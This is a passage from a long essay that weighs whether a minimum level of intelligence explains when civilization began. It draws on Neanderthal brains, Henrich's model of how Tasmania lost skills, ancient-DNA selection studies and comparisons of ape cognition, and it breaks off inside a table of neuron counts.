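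An intelligence gap of 0.14 standard deviations would lower the hazard of building a civilization by only 28%, even if that hazard rises tenfold per standard deviation. Someone who thinks Neanderthals were less intelligent than humans can still place the threshold between the two species. However, for intelligence to explain why only humans built a civilization, the gap must be much larger than Neanderthal brains suggest, or the hazard must rise extraordinarily steeply with intelligence.

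If Neanderthals were as intelligent as us, how much this weakens the claim depends on when they became so. Suppose both species inherited enough intelligence for civilization from their common ancestor 600,000 years ago. At the long-run rates estimated from brain volume, our lineage would have risen another 1.5 to 2.4 standard deviations before farming began, which would put us well above the minimum. But Neanderthals found in a Spanish cave from 430,000 years ago had brains of only about 1,230 cubic centimetres, so the two lineages may instead have become more intelligent in parallel. If Neanderthals reached the minimum only in their last 100,000 years, they went no longer than an ice age without using it to build a civilization, and the loose version of the claim still stands.

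## Tasmania and the dependence of technology on population

Small numbers may have kept Neanderthals from building up knowledge, but they may also have been less capable than we are. Tasmania, a large island south of Australia, is a clearer case because its people were modern humans, as intelligent as any others. Rising seas cut them off from the mainland for about 10,000 years. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland. If isolation caused the difference, technology depends on how many people share it as well as on how intelligent they are, so no single level of intelligence can be the minimum for civilization.

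### The Tasmanian toolkit

The best-known account of the Tasmanian case is Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea flooded the land they had crossed, leaving a strait that is now 200 kilometres wide. By one estimate, about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. They had about 24 kinds of tool, including one-piece spears and throwing clubs, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

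Archaeologists disagree about how much of this difference was a loss.

| Reported loss | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Present at least 18,000 years ago, gone by about 3,500 years ago | Few dispute the loss, but the tools were simple |
| Fishing | Fish bones common 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, gone by 3,800 years ago | Some of the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals |
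| Warm, fitted clothing | Wear on similar bone tools suggests that people used them to make clothes | The evidence is indirect |
| Boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, barbed spears | Mainlanders had them | Tasmanians may never have had them |

The bone tools disappeared gradually. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago, there was one for every 15. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer, and people brought the stone from further away.

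Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only the loss of bone points. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, mined ochre, strung shell necklaces and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which is harder than making a bone point. Their songs, dances and stories were probably harder to learn too. Henrich, however, describes the canoes as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

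Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to stop fishing. A textbook summary from Thames & Hudson links the change to a shift in the environment, after which hunters concentrated on land game and on seals and birds, which have more fat than fish. Henrich doubts that this explains the whole pattern. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and ate similar animals, yet they used bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and had contact with larger groups to the north.

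Henrich also compares the Tasmanians with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. Their equipment for getting food was as simple as the Tasmanians'. This fits the idea that isolation was responsible, although foragers in the tropics tend to have simpler tools anyway. A better parallel may be the Torres Islands in the Pacific, where a visitor in the early twentieth century found people relying on bamboo rafts too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. Their ancestors must have arrived in seagoing canoes, and islanders are unlikely to have stopped needing them.

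The case for a general decline in Tasmania is therefore weak. But whether the Tasmanians lost the missing tools or never acquired them, they ended up with a very different toolkit from equally able people across the strait, so simple technology is poor evidence of low intelligence.

### How a smaller population could lose skills

Henrich's model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. It follows one craft, such as making nets, in a population of N learners.

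1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Copying is imperfect, and the most likely result falls short of the original by an amount α.
3. Results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side.
4. In a population with that spread, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the mean.
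5. The upper tail pulls the learners' mean 0.577β above the most likely result, so the next generation's average is the old best, minus α, plus 0.577β.

Combining the last two steps gives the change in average skill per generation:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is smaller. For a hard craft with α/β = 9, the break-even population is about 4,550 learners. Any one learner has only about one chance in 8,100 of matching the master, but among several thousand, somebody often does.

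If results vary more, so that β rises by 10%, the break-even population falls to about 2,010. More variation helps because the next generation copies unusually good results. A higher β does not mean that learners are better. Better learners would lose less in copying, which would lower α, and a 10% lower α cuts the break-even population to about 1,850.

N counts only the people who might learn the craft. Henrich estimates that 4,000 Tasmanians would include 800 to 1,000 learners, because men and women did different work and children, and perhaps the old, were not learning new crafts. A pool of 4,000 learners can sustain any craft with α/β below about 8.9, and a pool of 1,000 any craft below about 7.5. If rising seas reduced the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, a craft with an α/β of 8 would go from gaining 0.9β in each generation to losing 0.5β, and people would end up with an easier version of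 it. Simple crafts could keep improving, as Tasmanian stone tools did.

Vaesen and colleagues object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if nobody seeks out the best practitioner. They add that people can make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes p times as fast but the break-even population stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if p is zero, and Aka foragers in central Africa do learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

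The values of α and β are a bigger problem. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment, and without such estimates nobody can say which crafts 1,000 people could sustain. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that the model works as claimed only if the best practitioners are implausibly skilled.

### A threshold that depends on numbers

If ability lowers α, a smaller population of abler people can maintain the same craft as a larger population of less able ones. The minimum intelligence for civilization then depends on population size. The table shows how many learners other species would need to maintain a craft for which α/β = 9 in humans.

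| Average loss in copying | Learners needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% smaller than ours | 1,850 |
| Same as ours | 4,550 |
| 10% larger | 11,200 |
| 50% larger | 410,000 |
| Twice as large | 37 million |

A slightly less intelligent species could reach civilization if it were more numerous or better connected. A much less intelligent one could not, because it would need a population larger than the few million people alive when farming began. History News Network quotes Henrich as saying that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". In his model, doubling the number of learners helps exactly as much as reducing the loss in copying by about 8%, so the remark is true only if a species can double its numbers more easily than it can become 8% better at learning.

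For any population size, the model has a sharp threshold, like the earlier model with forgetting, and that favours Bostrom's claim. But we can't convert a change in α into standard deviations of ability, because nobody has measured how the two relate.

Population size matters far more in other models. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, the number of tools a society has grows with the square of its population, or with the fourth power for tools that combine existing ones. Halving the population would then eliminate at least three quarters of the tools. If that were right, a species could make up for much lower ability with a modestly larger population.

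### Evidence from real societies

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. By their count, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited crab trap has 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five or six times as many kinds of tool, far fewer than if the number grew with the square of the population.

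*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same tendency in 40 societies that produced their own food. Differences in population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. The risk of running short of food did not explain the result.

The evidence for an effect of population is weaker among foragers, who had to invent farming. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other explanation. Only Kline and Boyd's study and one of food-producing societies supported an effect of population. In four of the other six, only environmental risk was associated with complex tools, perhaps because people who might starve if a hunt fails need specialized equipment. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* reaches a similar conclusion about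 foragers and argues that even the Oceanic data do not fit Henrich's model.

Specialization could also explain the positive results. Large societies tend to have specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who get more practice at a single craft. This could make tools more complex even though specialization reduces the number of people learning each craft. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither supporting study controlled for specialization.

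Henrich and colleagues object to how the negative studies counted people. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, so a small group that regularly meets its neighbours can belong to a very large network. Tasmania was unusual because the sea clearly limited the network. However, Henrich and colleagues left the archaeological criticisms of the Tasmanian case for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on one example.

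Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that some of the negative studies reuse the same data, and that risk determines which tools people need while population limits which ones they can keep. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people shared knowledge. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions that population may matter more in farming societies than among foragers. In that case, population would help explain how civilization grew once farming had begun, but would do less to explain why farming began so late.

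### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of counting people. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one from 2013 in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make their own and learn from each other. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and players more often kept making both kinds.

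By the end, 8 of the 15 pairs made only arrowheads, compared with 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of 16. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the results were about what one would expect if each player had a 20% chance of making nets, whatever the group's size. Larger groups kept the net because they had more members who might make it, and the individual members were not clearly better at the task.

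That is the simplest way for a larger population to preserve knowledge, but it doesn't explain how people develop complex tools in the first place. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that the experiment was about keeping a technology, not making it more complex.

Other experiments tested whether skills improve, with mixed results. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which people learned difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Skills improved much more when each newcomer could watch five predecessors than when each could watch only one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, paper planes flew farther over time when people studied one earlier design before making their own, but not when they studied two or four. Having more designs to compare may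 have overloaded their memory, which would mean that using what a large group knows also depends on individual ability.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, studied the effects of individual ability and numbers in one experiment by mixing people with simple computer programs that could also learn. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made things more complex than any isolated person could make in the same time. This supports a trade-off between ability and numbers, though the experiment can't show how many more people would make up for a given loss of ability in a whole species over thousands of years.

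### Contact between groups

A population can also gain access to more knowledge without growing. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, simulated 100 groups over 100 generations. People learned first from a parent and then, in some cases, from a more skilled adult, and some moved between groups. When groups were ten times as dense in one half of the simulated world, that half reached a higher level of skill, even though people could cross between the halves. More migration had the same effect as larger groups. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, so contact mattered more than the total population.

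Powell and colleagues used this to explain why beads, engravings and complex tools appeared in southern Africa around 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared, and returned much later. Genetic estimates suggested that when these objects first appeared, sub-Saharan Africa was about as densely populated as Europe was 45,000 years ago, when similar objects became common there. Their explanation requires no late change in the brain. But Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates in which Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago and Europe's was at a low point when its innovations appeared. Because the population estimates are so unstable, their match with the dates of the objects is weak evidence for the explanation.

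Too much contact can also slow the accumulation of knowledge. Derex and Mesoudi describe models and an experiment in which very well-connected groups settled on the same solutions and had fewer different ideas to combine. Knowledge accumulated fastest when groups had some contact but remained distinct. Many small groups that meet occasionally, as foragers often do, may therefore accumulate knowledge faster than their numbers alone suggest.

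### When culture began to accumulate

In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date the beginning of cumulative culture, in which people improve knowledge over generations until no individual could invent it alone. They counted the steps in 62 methods of making stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these with tools made by other primates, by untrained people and by striking stones at random, which took one to six steps. Methods older than 1.8 million years took two to four steps, those from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago took four to seven, and later ones took up to 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture was probably under way by about 600,000 years ago, roughly when our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals.

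Culture may have begun accumulating before this date, since wooden tools and knowledge of plants and animals seldom leave traces. Even if the date is right, culture had been accumulating for more than half a million years before anyone farmed. People therefore had the minimum intelligence needed to accumulate knowledge long before civilization began.

Henrich's model suggests how such a long wait could happen. As a craft becomes more elaborate, it gets harder to copy, so α rises until improvement stops. Improvement stops at α/β = 7.5 with 1,000 learners, 9.8 with 10,000 and 14.4 with a million. Raising this limit by one requires 2.7 times as many learners. A culture can therefore accumulate knowledge up to a limit and then stay there, unless its discoveries also allow many more people to live, as farming does but better spears and baskets seldom do.

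### Whether numbers are a rival to intelligence

A defender of Bostrom's claim can reply that intelligence affects technology partly through population. Cleverer foragers find more food and survive in colder places, so there are more of them to learn from. Henrich accepts that population size, density and contact are not independent of skill, and Powell and colleagues suggest that accumulated skills could raise population density. If so, our ancestors' small numbers during the last interglacial might have resulted from lower ability.

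The reply can't explain differences between living or recent peoples. The sea reduced the Tasmanians' network of contacts without changing their mental abilities, and Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula mainly because it is larger and more fertile. The reply also doesn't fully explain why there were so few people during the last interglacial. *Homo sapiens* had yet to reach most of the world, and spreading across continents takes time as well as ability.

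The reply is more convincing over hundreds of thousands of years. Foragers can fill a continent within a few thousand years of reaching it, so in the long run their numbers depend on their abilities and the amount of usable land. The trade-off between ability and numbers then leaves only one minimum level of intelligence on any one planet, but that minimum varies from planet to planet. In Henrich's model, a species confined to an island with room for 1,000 learners could sustain the same crafts as a species with a million learners only if it lost no more than about half as much skill in copying.

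## Human brains and genes since the last ice age

The estimates so far use living people as a stand-in for the first farmers. This works only if human intelligence has barely changed since takeoff, as the argument for Bostrom's claim assumes. If intelligence has risen since farming began, the first farmers were nearer the minimum than we are. If it has fallen, they had more than it takes to keep a civilization going, although starting one may take more. If it hasn't changed, we can tell how near the minimum they were only from the other cases.

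### Whether brains have shrunk

Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that people in the ice age had larger brains than we do. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date the change using the brain volumes of 985 fossil and recent skulls from the past 10 million years, 699 of them from the Holocene. They found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, slowed about 1.5 million years ago, and gave way to a steep decline about 3,000 years ago, give or take 2,000 years. Their fitted decline was about 11% in 3,000 years, some 50 times as fast as the earlier growth. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once large societies let them store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions together.

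In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that only 23 of the skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. These came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. More than half of the sample dated from the most recent century, including 165 skulls of Australian hunter-gatherers. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls century by century and found no shift in the trend over the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. However, their paper gives almost the same slope and margin of error for both periods, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is hard to tell how large a decline their method could have missed.

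*Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) replied that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. The team removed a disputed nineteenth-century collection, added skulls from the poorly sampled period and compared simple averages. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the Holocene averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres. Recent people averaged 1,304 in the team's own sample and 1,349 in an older survey of 5,288 skulls from 122 ethnic groups. The difference of 109 to 154 cubic centimetres is about one standard deviation. The anthropologist Maciej Henneberg had found a similar fall in more than 14,000 skulls, most of which occurred in the past 3,000 years.

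These comparisons make some decline since the ice age likely, but they are weak evidence of when it began. The 136 older skulls cover almost 290,000 years, and they may overrepresent large people if thick, heavy skulls survive better. A computer model of brain evolution in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* also produces a decline, but it is only about 20 grams and starts around 180,000 years ago. Each step in that model covers 11,500 years, so it could hardly show a change within the Holocene.

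### What smaller brains would mean

Published correlations between brain volume and intelligence vary. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a large single study that found 0.19, below the 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis that found 0.31 in healthy adults and up to 0.39 in studies with better intelligence tests. If brain volume did fall by one standard deviation, these correlations would predict a loss of 3 to 6 IQ points.

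Even that small loss would follow only if brain size itself affects intelligence. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, yet the sexes have very similar average IQs. Holocene people also had smaller bodies, although the anthropologist John Hawks has estimated that this accounts for only about 22 cubic centimetres of the decline. Cattle, pigs, horses and llamas all have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and some researchers think humans likewise became tamer by excluding violent people from their groups. In that case, smaller brains might have more to do with temperament than with reasoning.

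Brain size can also change without genetic change. According to *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in Americans born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s. Most of the difference remained after adjusting for height. Forty years is too short for evolution to have caused this, so the most likely causes are better food and health in childhood. Poor diets and disease in crowded villages could likewise have made early farmers' brains smaller. But people in rich countries today eat far better than early farmers did, and their brains still seem to be smaller than those of ice-age people, so poor nutrition probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

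*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that technology advanced faster in the Holocene than ever before, while brains became about 10% smaller. This casts doubt on using brain volume to trace the rise of intelligence, as the estimates of r, the rate of that rise, had to do. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* adds to the doubt. It compares six models of how skulls changed from early *Homo* onwards and finds that random drift and long periods without change fit the shape of the braincase better than steady selection for larger brains.

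### Natural selection in ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons offers a more direct way to look for evolution since farming began. The largest study comes from the Harvard laboratory of the geneticist David Reich and covers West Eurasia, meaning Europe and the neighbouring parts of the Middle East. A first version, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), used DNA from 8,433 people. The published version, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), used DNA from 15,836 ancient people from the past 18,000 years and 6,438 living ones. It reported new data for 10,016 of the ancient people. Reich says in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that this one paper doubled the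 published literature on ancient human DNA.

The main difficulty is that a gene variant can become more common simply because people who carried it moved in. The method deals with this in three steps.

1. For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers predict how common it should be among a person's contemporaries from that person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample. This accounts for migration and mixing.
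2. They test whether knowing when the person lived improves the prediction. If a variant kept rising in many separate places and periods, selection probably favoured it.
3. For traits that depend on many variants, they add the variants up, weighting each by its statistical association with the trait in living people. The sum is called a polygenic score, and the researchers test whether its average changed in the same way.

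Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where they were at least 99% confident of selection, although selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of genetic variants. Several polygenic scores also changed.

| What the score predicts in living people | Change per 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|
| Results on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
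| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Brain volume | No significant change |

Nearly all of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. In Dwarkesh's interview *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Reich says that the score for intelligence tests rose fastest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume shows no trend, which suggests that selection did not shrink brains in West Eurasia, unless the score is too crude to show such a change.

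Geneticists have mistaken the effects of population history for selection before. Of 38 places in the genome where earlier scans had reported selection in the region, 20 failed to reach the new study's threshold, mostly because those scans had not fully corrected for mixing between populations. The new method passed a check for this error when its correction removed an enormous apparent change in the height score over time. Akbari and colleagues also recalculated the schooling result with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is separate, and still found an increase. But weights from family studies, which avoid the problem altogether by comparing relatives, gave a much weaker signal that would not have passed the study's threshold for significance.

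In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks welcomes the evidence that human evolution sped up, which his team had inferred from living people's genomes in 2007. He considers the polygenic scores the study's most controversial part. He also notes that the method assumes constant selection and is likely to miss traits for which selection changed direction. The same laboratory has since applied the method to about 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and found 40 variants under selection, in a broadly similar pattern. Comparable evidence from hot regions such as Africa will be harder to get.

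### Why the scores cannot measure ancient intelligence

The weights in a polygenic score come from surveys of living people, in which geneticists look for variants slightly more common in people who, for example, stayed longer at school. A score built this way predicts how long people stay in modern schools. There were no schools for most of the past 10,000 years, and a variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom raises the score whether or not it would have helped a shepherd.

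The associations also include influences that do not act through a child's own brain. Parents provide the home as well as the genes. If variants that keep parents at school longer also lead them to keep more books at home, their children do better partly because of the books. According to *Reply to Harden on genetic confounding* (2022), as little as a quarter to a third of the variation in schooling that polygenic scores explain comes from the direct effects of a person's own genes. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* describes a related problem called downward causation, in which society creates the link between a gene and an outcome. If teachers favoured tall children, for example, variants that increase height would also be associated with more schooling.

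Scores become less accurate when researchers apply them to people unlike those in the original survey. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to sit near variants that do. As Hawks explains, this pairing differs between populations, including between past and present ones, so a marker that helps predict a trait in modern Britain may not do so in a Bronze Age village. Some variants that affected ancient people's abilities may also have died out, and surveys of living people cannot detect them. Differences in average score between groups of different ancestry therefore do not indicate differences in ability.

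Finally, the same variants affect many traits. Those that raise the schooling score tend to be associated with less body fat, a lower risk of diabetes, a faster walking pace and having children later. Selection on any of these traits could also have raised the schooling score. Reich suggests that selection may have favored something like the ability to put off rewards, or a tendency to have fewer children and invest more in each. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the part of the schooling score that reflects test performance from the part that reflects other qualities, and found that both had risen by similar amounts.

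An increase of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a smaller increase in intelligence. If the score accounts for 10% of the variation in test results, its correlation with them is 0.32, and the predicted gain is only 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points. The true change could have been several times larger if variants missing from the score changed in frequency in the same direction, or zero if selection was acting on something else.

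### If ability did rise

A gain of 0.23 standard deviations in 10,000 years would be six to nine times the long-run rate estimated from brain volume. It would weaken the assumption that intelligence has no time to rise once takeoff has begun, and it would put the first farmers of West Eurasia slightly nearer the minimum than their living descendants are. But it would hardly affect the loose version of the claim. If each standard deviation multiplies the chance of takeoff in a given period by ten, those farmers would have had about 60% of the chance of a population with today's abilities.

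The timing also makes selection a poor explanation for the takeoff of civilization. People in the Fertile Crescent had farms, cities and writing more than 5,000 years ago, before the genetic score for intelligence tests began its fastest rise. Civilization is more likely to have changed selection than to have resulted from it. Reich himself thinks that by 50,000 years ago people had everything they needed for farming.

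### Clark's explanation of the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Gregory Clark proposed a much later role for selection in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). English wills from around 1600 show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The economy grew too slowly to keep all those children rich, so many of them took humbler occupations. Clark argued that they brought qualities such as patience, hard work and an interest in education, which spread through English society by upbringing and perhaps also by genes. He believed this had helped make the Industrial Revolution possible by the eighteenth century.

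The economist Deirdre McCloskey replied in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that inherited advantages fade too quickly, because the children of exceptional people tend to be closer to the average. This objection is stronger against inheritance by upbringing than by genes. Clark's mechanism is fast enough in principle. If each standard deviation of wealth brought 20% more surviving children, wealth had a correlation of 0.3 with some useful trait, and genes accounted for half of the variation in that trait, the population's average would rise by roughly 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or a little over half a standard deviation in 500 years.

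The ancient genomes give little support to the idea that the richest families spread such qualities genetically. If they had, the scores for schooling and income should have kept rising, but Akbari and colleagues found almost no trend in the schooling and intelligence scores over the past 2,000 years. However, their result is an average over all of West Eurasia and could hide a few centuries of selection in England. Evidence from Iceland shows that economic growth depends little on these scores. Reich cites a 2017 study that found the schooling score there fell by about 0.1 standard deviations over a century, while Iceland became one of the richest countries in the world.

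Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution don't require any change in people. Robert Allen, another economic historian, argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers paid for themselves sooner in Britain than elsewhere. Japan and later South Korea industrialized within a few generations of starting, too few for their genes to have changed much. Clark answered that East Asia had gone through a weaker version of the same selection.

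If Clark were right about genes, the farmers of 1200 would have been below the threshold for industry, and people would have begun to industrialize soon after crossing it. That would support Bostrom's claim, if civilization is taken to mean industry. If Clark were wrong, the long delay between farming and industry would need another explanation, such as the price of coal.

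## Apes, dolphins and other clever animals without civilization

If intelligence was the last thing our ancestors needed before they could build a civilization, the main thing other clever animals lack should be enough intelligence. An animal that also lacks hands, or dies before it can teach its young, is a poor guide to how much intelligence civilization requires, because it would probably have failed however clever it was. Chimpanzees are the best comparison because they have hands, live on land, can survive past 40 and grow up in groups that make simple tools.

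### Chimpanzees and small children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution someone had demonstrated.

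| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gazes and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children's lead should have been about the same on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these to acquire most of their other abilities. They also allowed that the human speciality might instead be reasoning about things nobody can see, including other people's thoughts. This would explain why the children were better at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working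 out from a noise where a reward was.

The children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks depends heavily on the test of learning from demonstrations, which each participant did only three times. Without that test, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the groups differed in much more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who pointed things out to them, and most of the apes had not. The apes were also 3 to 21 years old. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the only two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, though two animals is a very small sample.

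Leavens and colleagues also complain that apes take these tests in cages. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites a review of one common kind of pointing test, in which 99% of the primates but less than 1% of the dogs were tested through a barrier. The few dogs tested that way did worse than the other dogs. The barrier matters less for Herrmann and colleagues' results, because the children they tested also sat behind a plexiglass window.

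In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues avoided the difference in age by comparing children, chimpanzees and bonobos who were all between two and four. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four, they were ahead on physical tasks too, while the apes had hardly improved. The tie in the 2007 results therefore holds only at one point in childhood, and adult humans and adult chimpanzees are not equal at physical reasoning.

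Monkeys and ravens did surprisingly well on versions of the same tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. Either these animals are closer in ability than their brain sizes suggest, or the tests are too coarse to detect the differences.

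Chimpanzees do fall short in intelligence, if intelligence includes learning from others, but they fall so far short that their failure to build a civilization hardly helps to locate the threshold. On the crude scale of brain volume, they are nearly eight standard deviations below us. Suppose humans are at the median takeoff level and the hazard of takeoff only doubles with each standard deviation. A species that stayed at the chimpanzee level would then wait an average of about 180 million years for takeoff, and would have a 96% chance of not taking off in the 6 to 7 million years since our lineages split. If the hazard rises tenfold with each standard deviation, failure is practically certain. The chimpanzees' failure therefore fits a gentle slope almost as well as a sharp threshold just below us.

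### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) write that few researchers now doubt that great apes have cultures. Groups of the same species behave differently in ways that genes and surroundings don't fully explain. Researchers still disagree about how apes acquire these behaviors. Some think each ape works them out for itself, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right object. If so, ape culture is limited to what a single ape could invent, and apes cannot have cumulative culture.

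van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a machine that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees, who lived in two groups, managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned by watching. One did so after seeing nine successes, while another watched 406 and never learned.

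Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found the same in bumblebees, which have roughly a million neurons. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which gave no reward, and then push a red one. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. When the researchers paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, 5 learned to open the box.

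These results make it unlikely that only humans can learn more than they could invent. In both experiments, however, people did the inventing. During training, the bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. A species whose members can copy a hard technique still needs one of them to discover it and another to improve it later.

Chimpanzees are also limited in their ability to learn by copying. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* describes four chimpanzees who failed to make or use sharp stone flakes even after people showed them how. Kanzi, a bonobo brought up among people, did learn to make flakes in the 1990s, though his were cruder than those of early humans. Kalan and Tennie warn against treating the performance of deprived captive animals as the upper limit of what apes can do.

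### Elephants, dolphins, crows and octopuses

Dolphins seem to be closest to us in brain size relative to body size. Among mammals, brain weight tends to rise with the ¾ power of body weight, so an animal 16 times heavier should have a brain 8 times heavier. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that human brains are 7.5 times larger than expected by this standard, bottlenose dolphins' 5.3 times and some monkeys' 4.8 times. But chimpanzees' brains are only two to three times larger, so by this measure chimpanzees would be less intelligent than those monkeys.

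Counting neurons avoids some of this trouble. The table gives approximate published figures. The cortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, does much of the animal's planning and reasoning. Birds use a region called the pallium for similar work.

| Animal | All neurons | In the cortex or pallium | Other obstacles to civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | – |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion | Few |
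| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | One trunk instead of two hands; most of the day spent eating |
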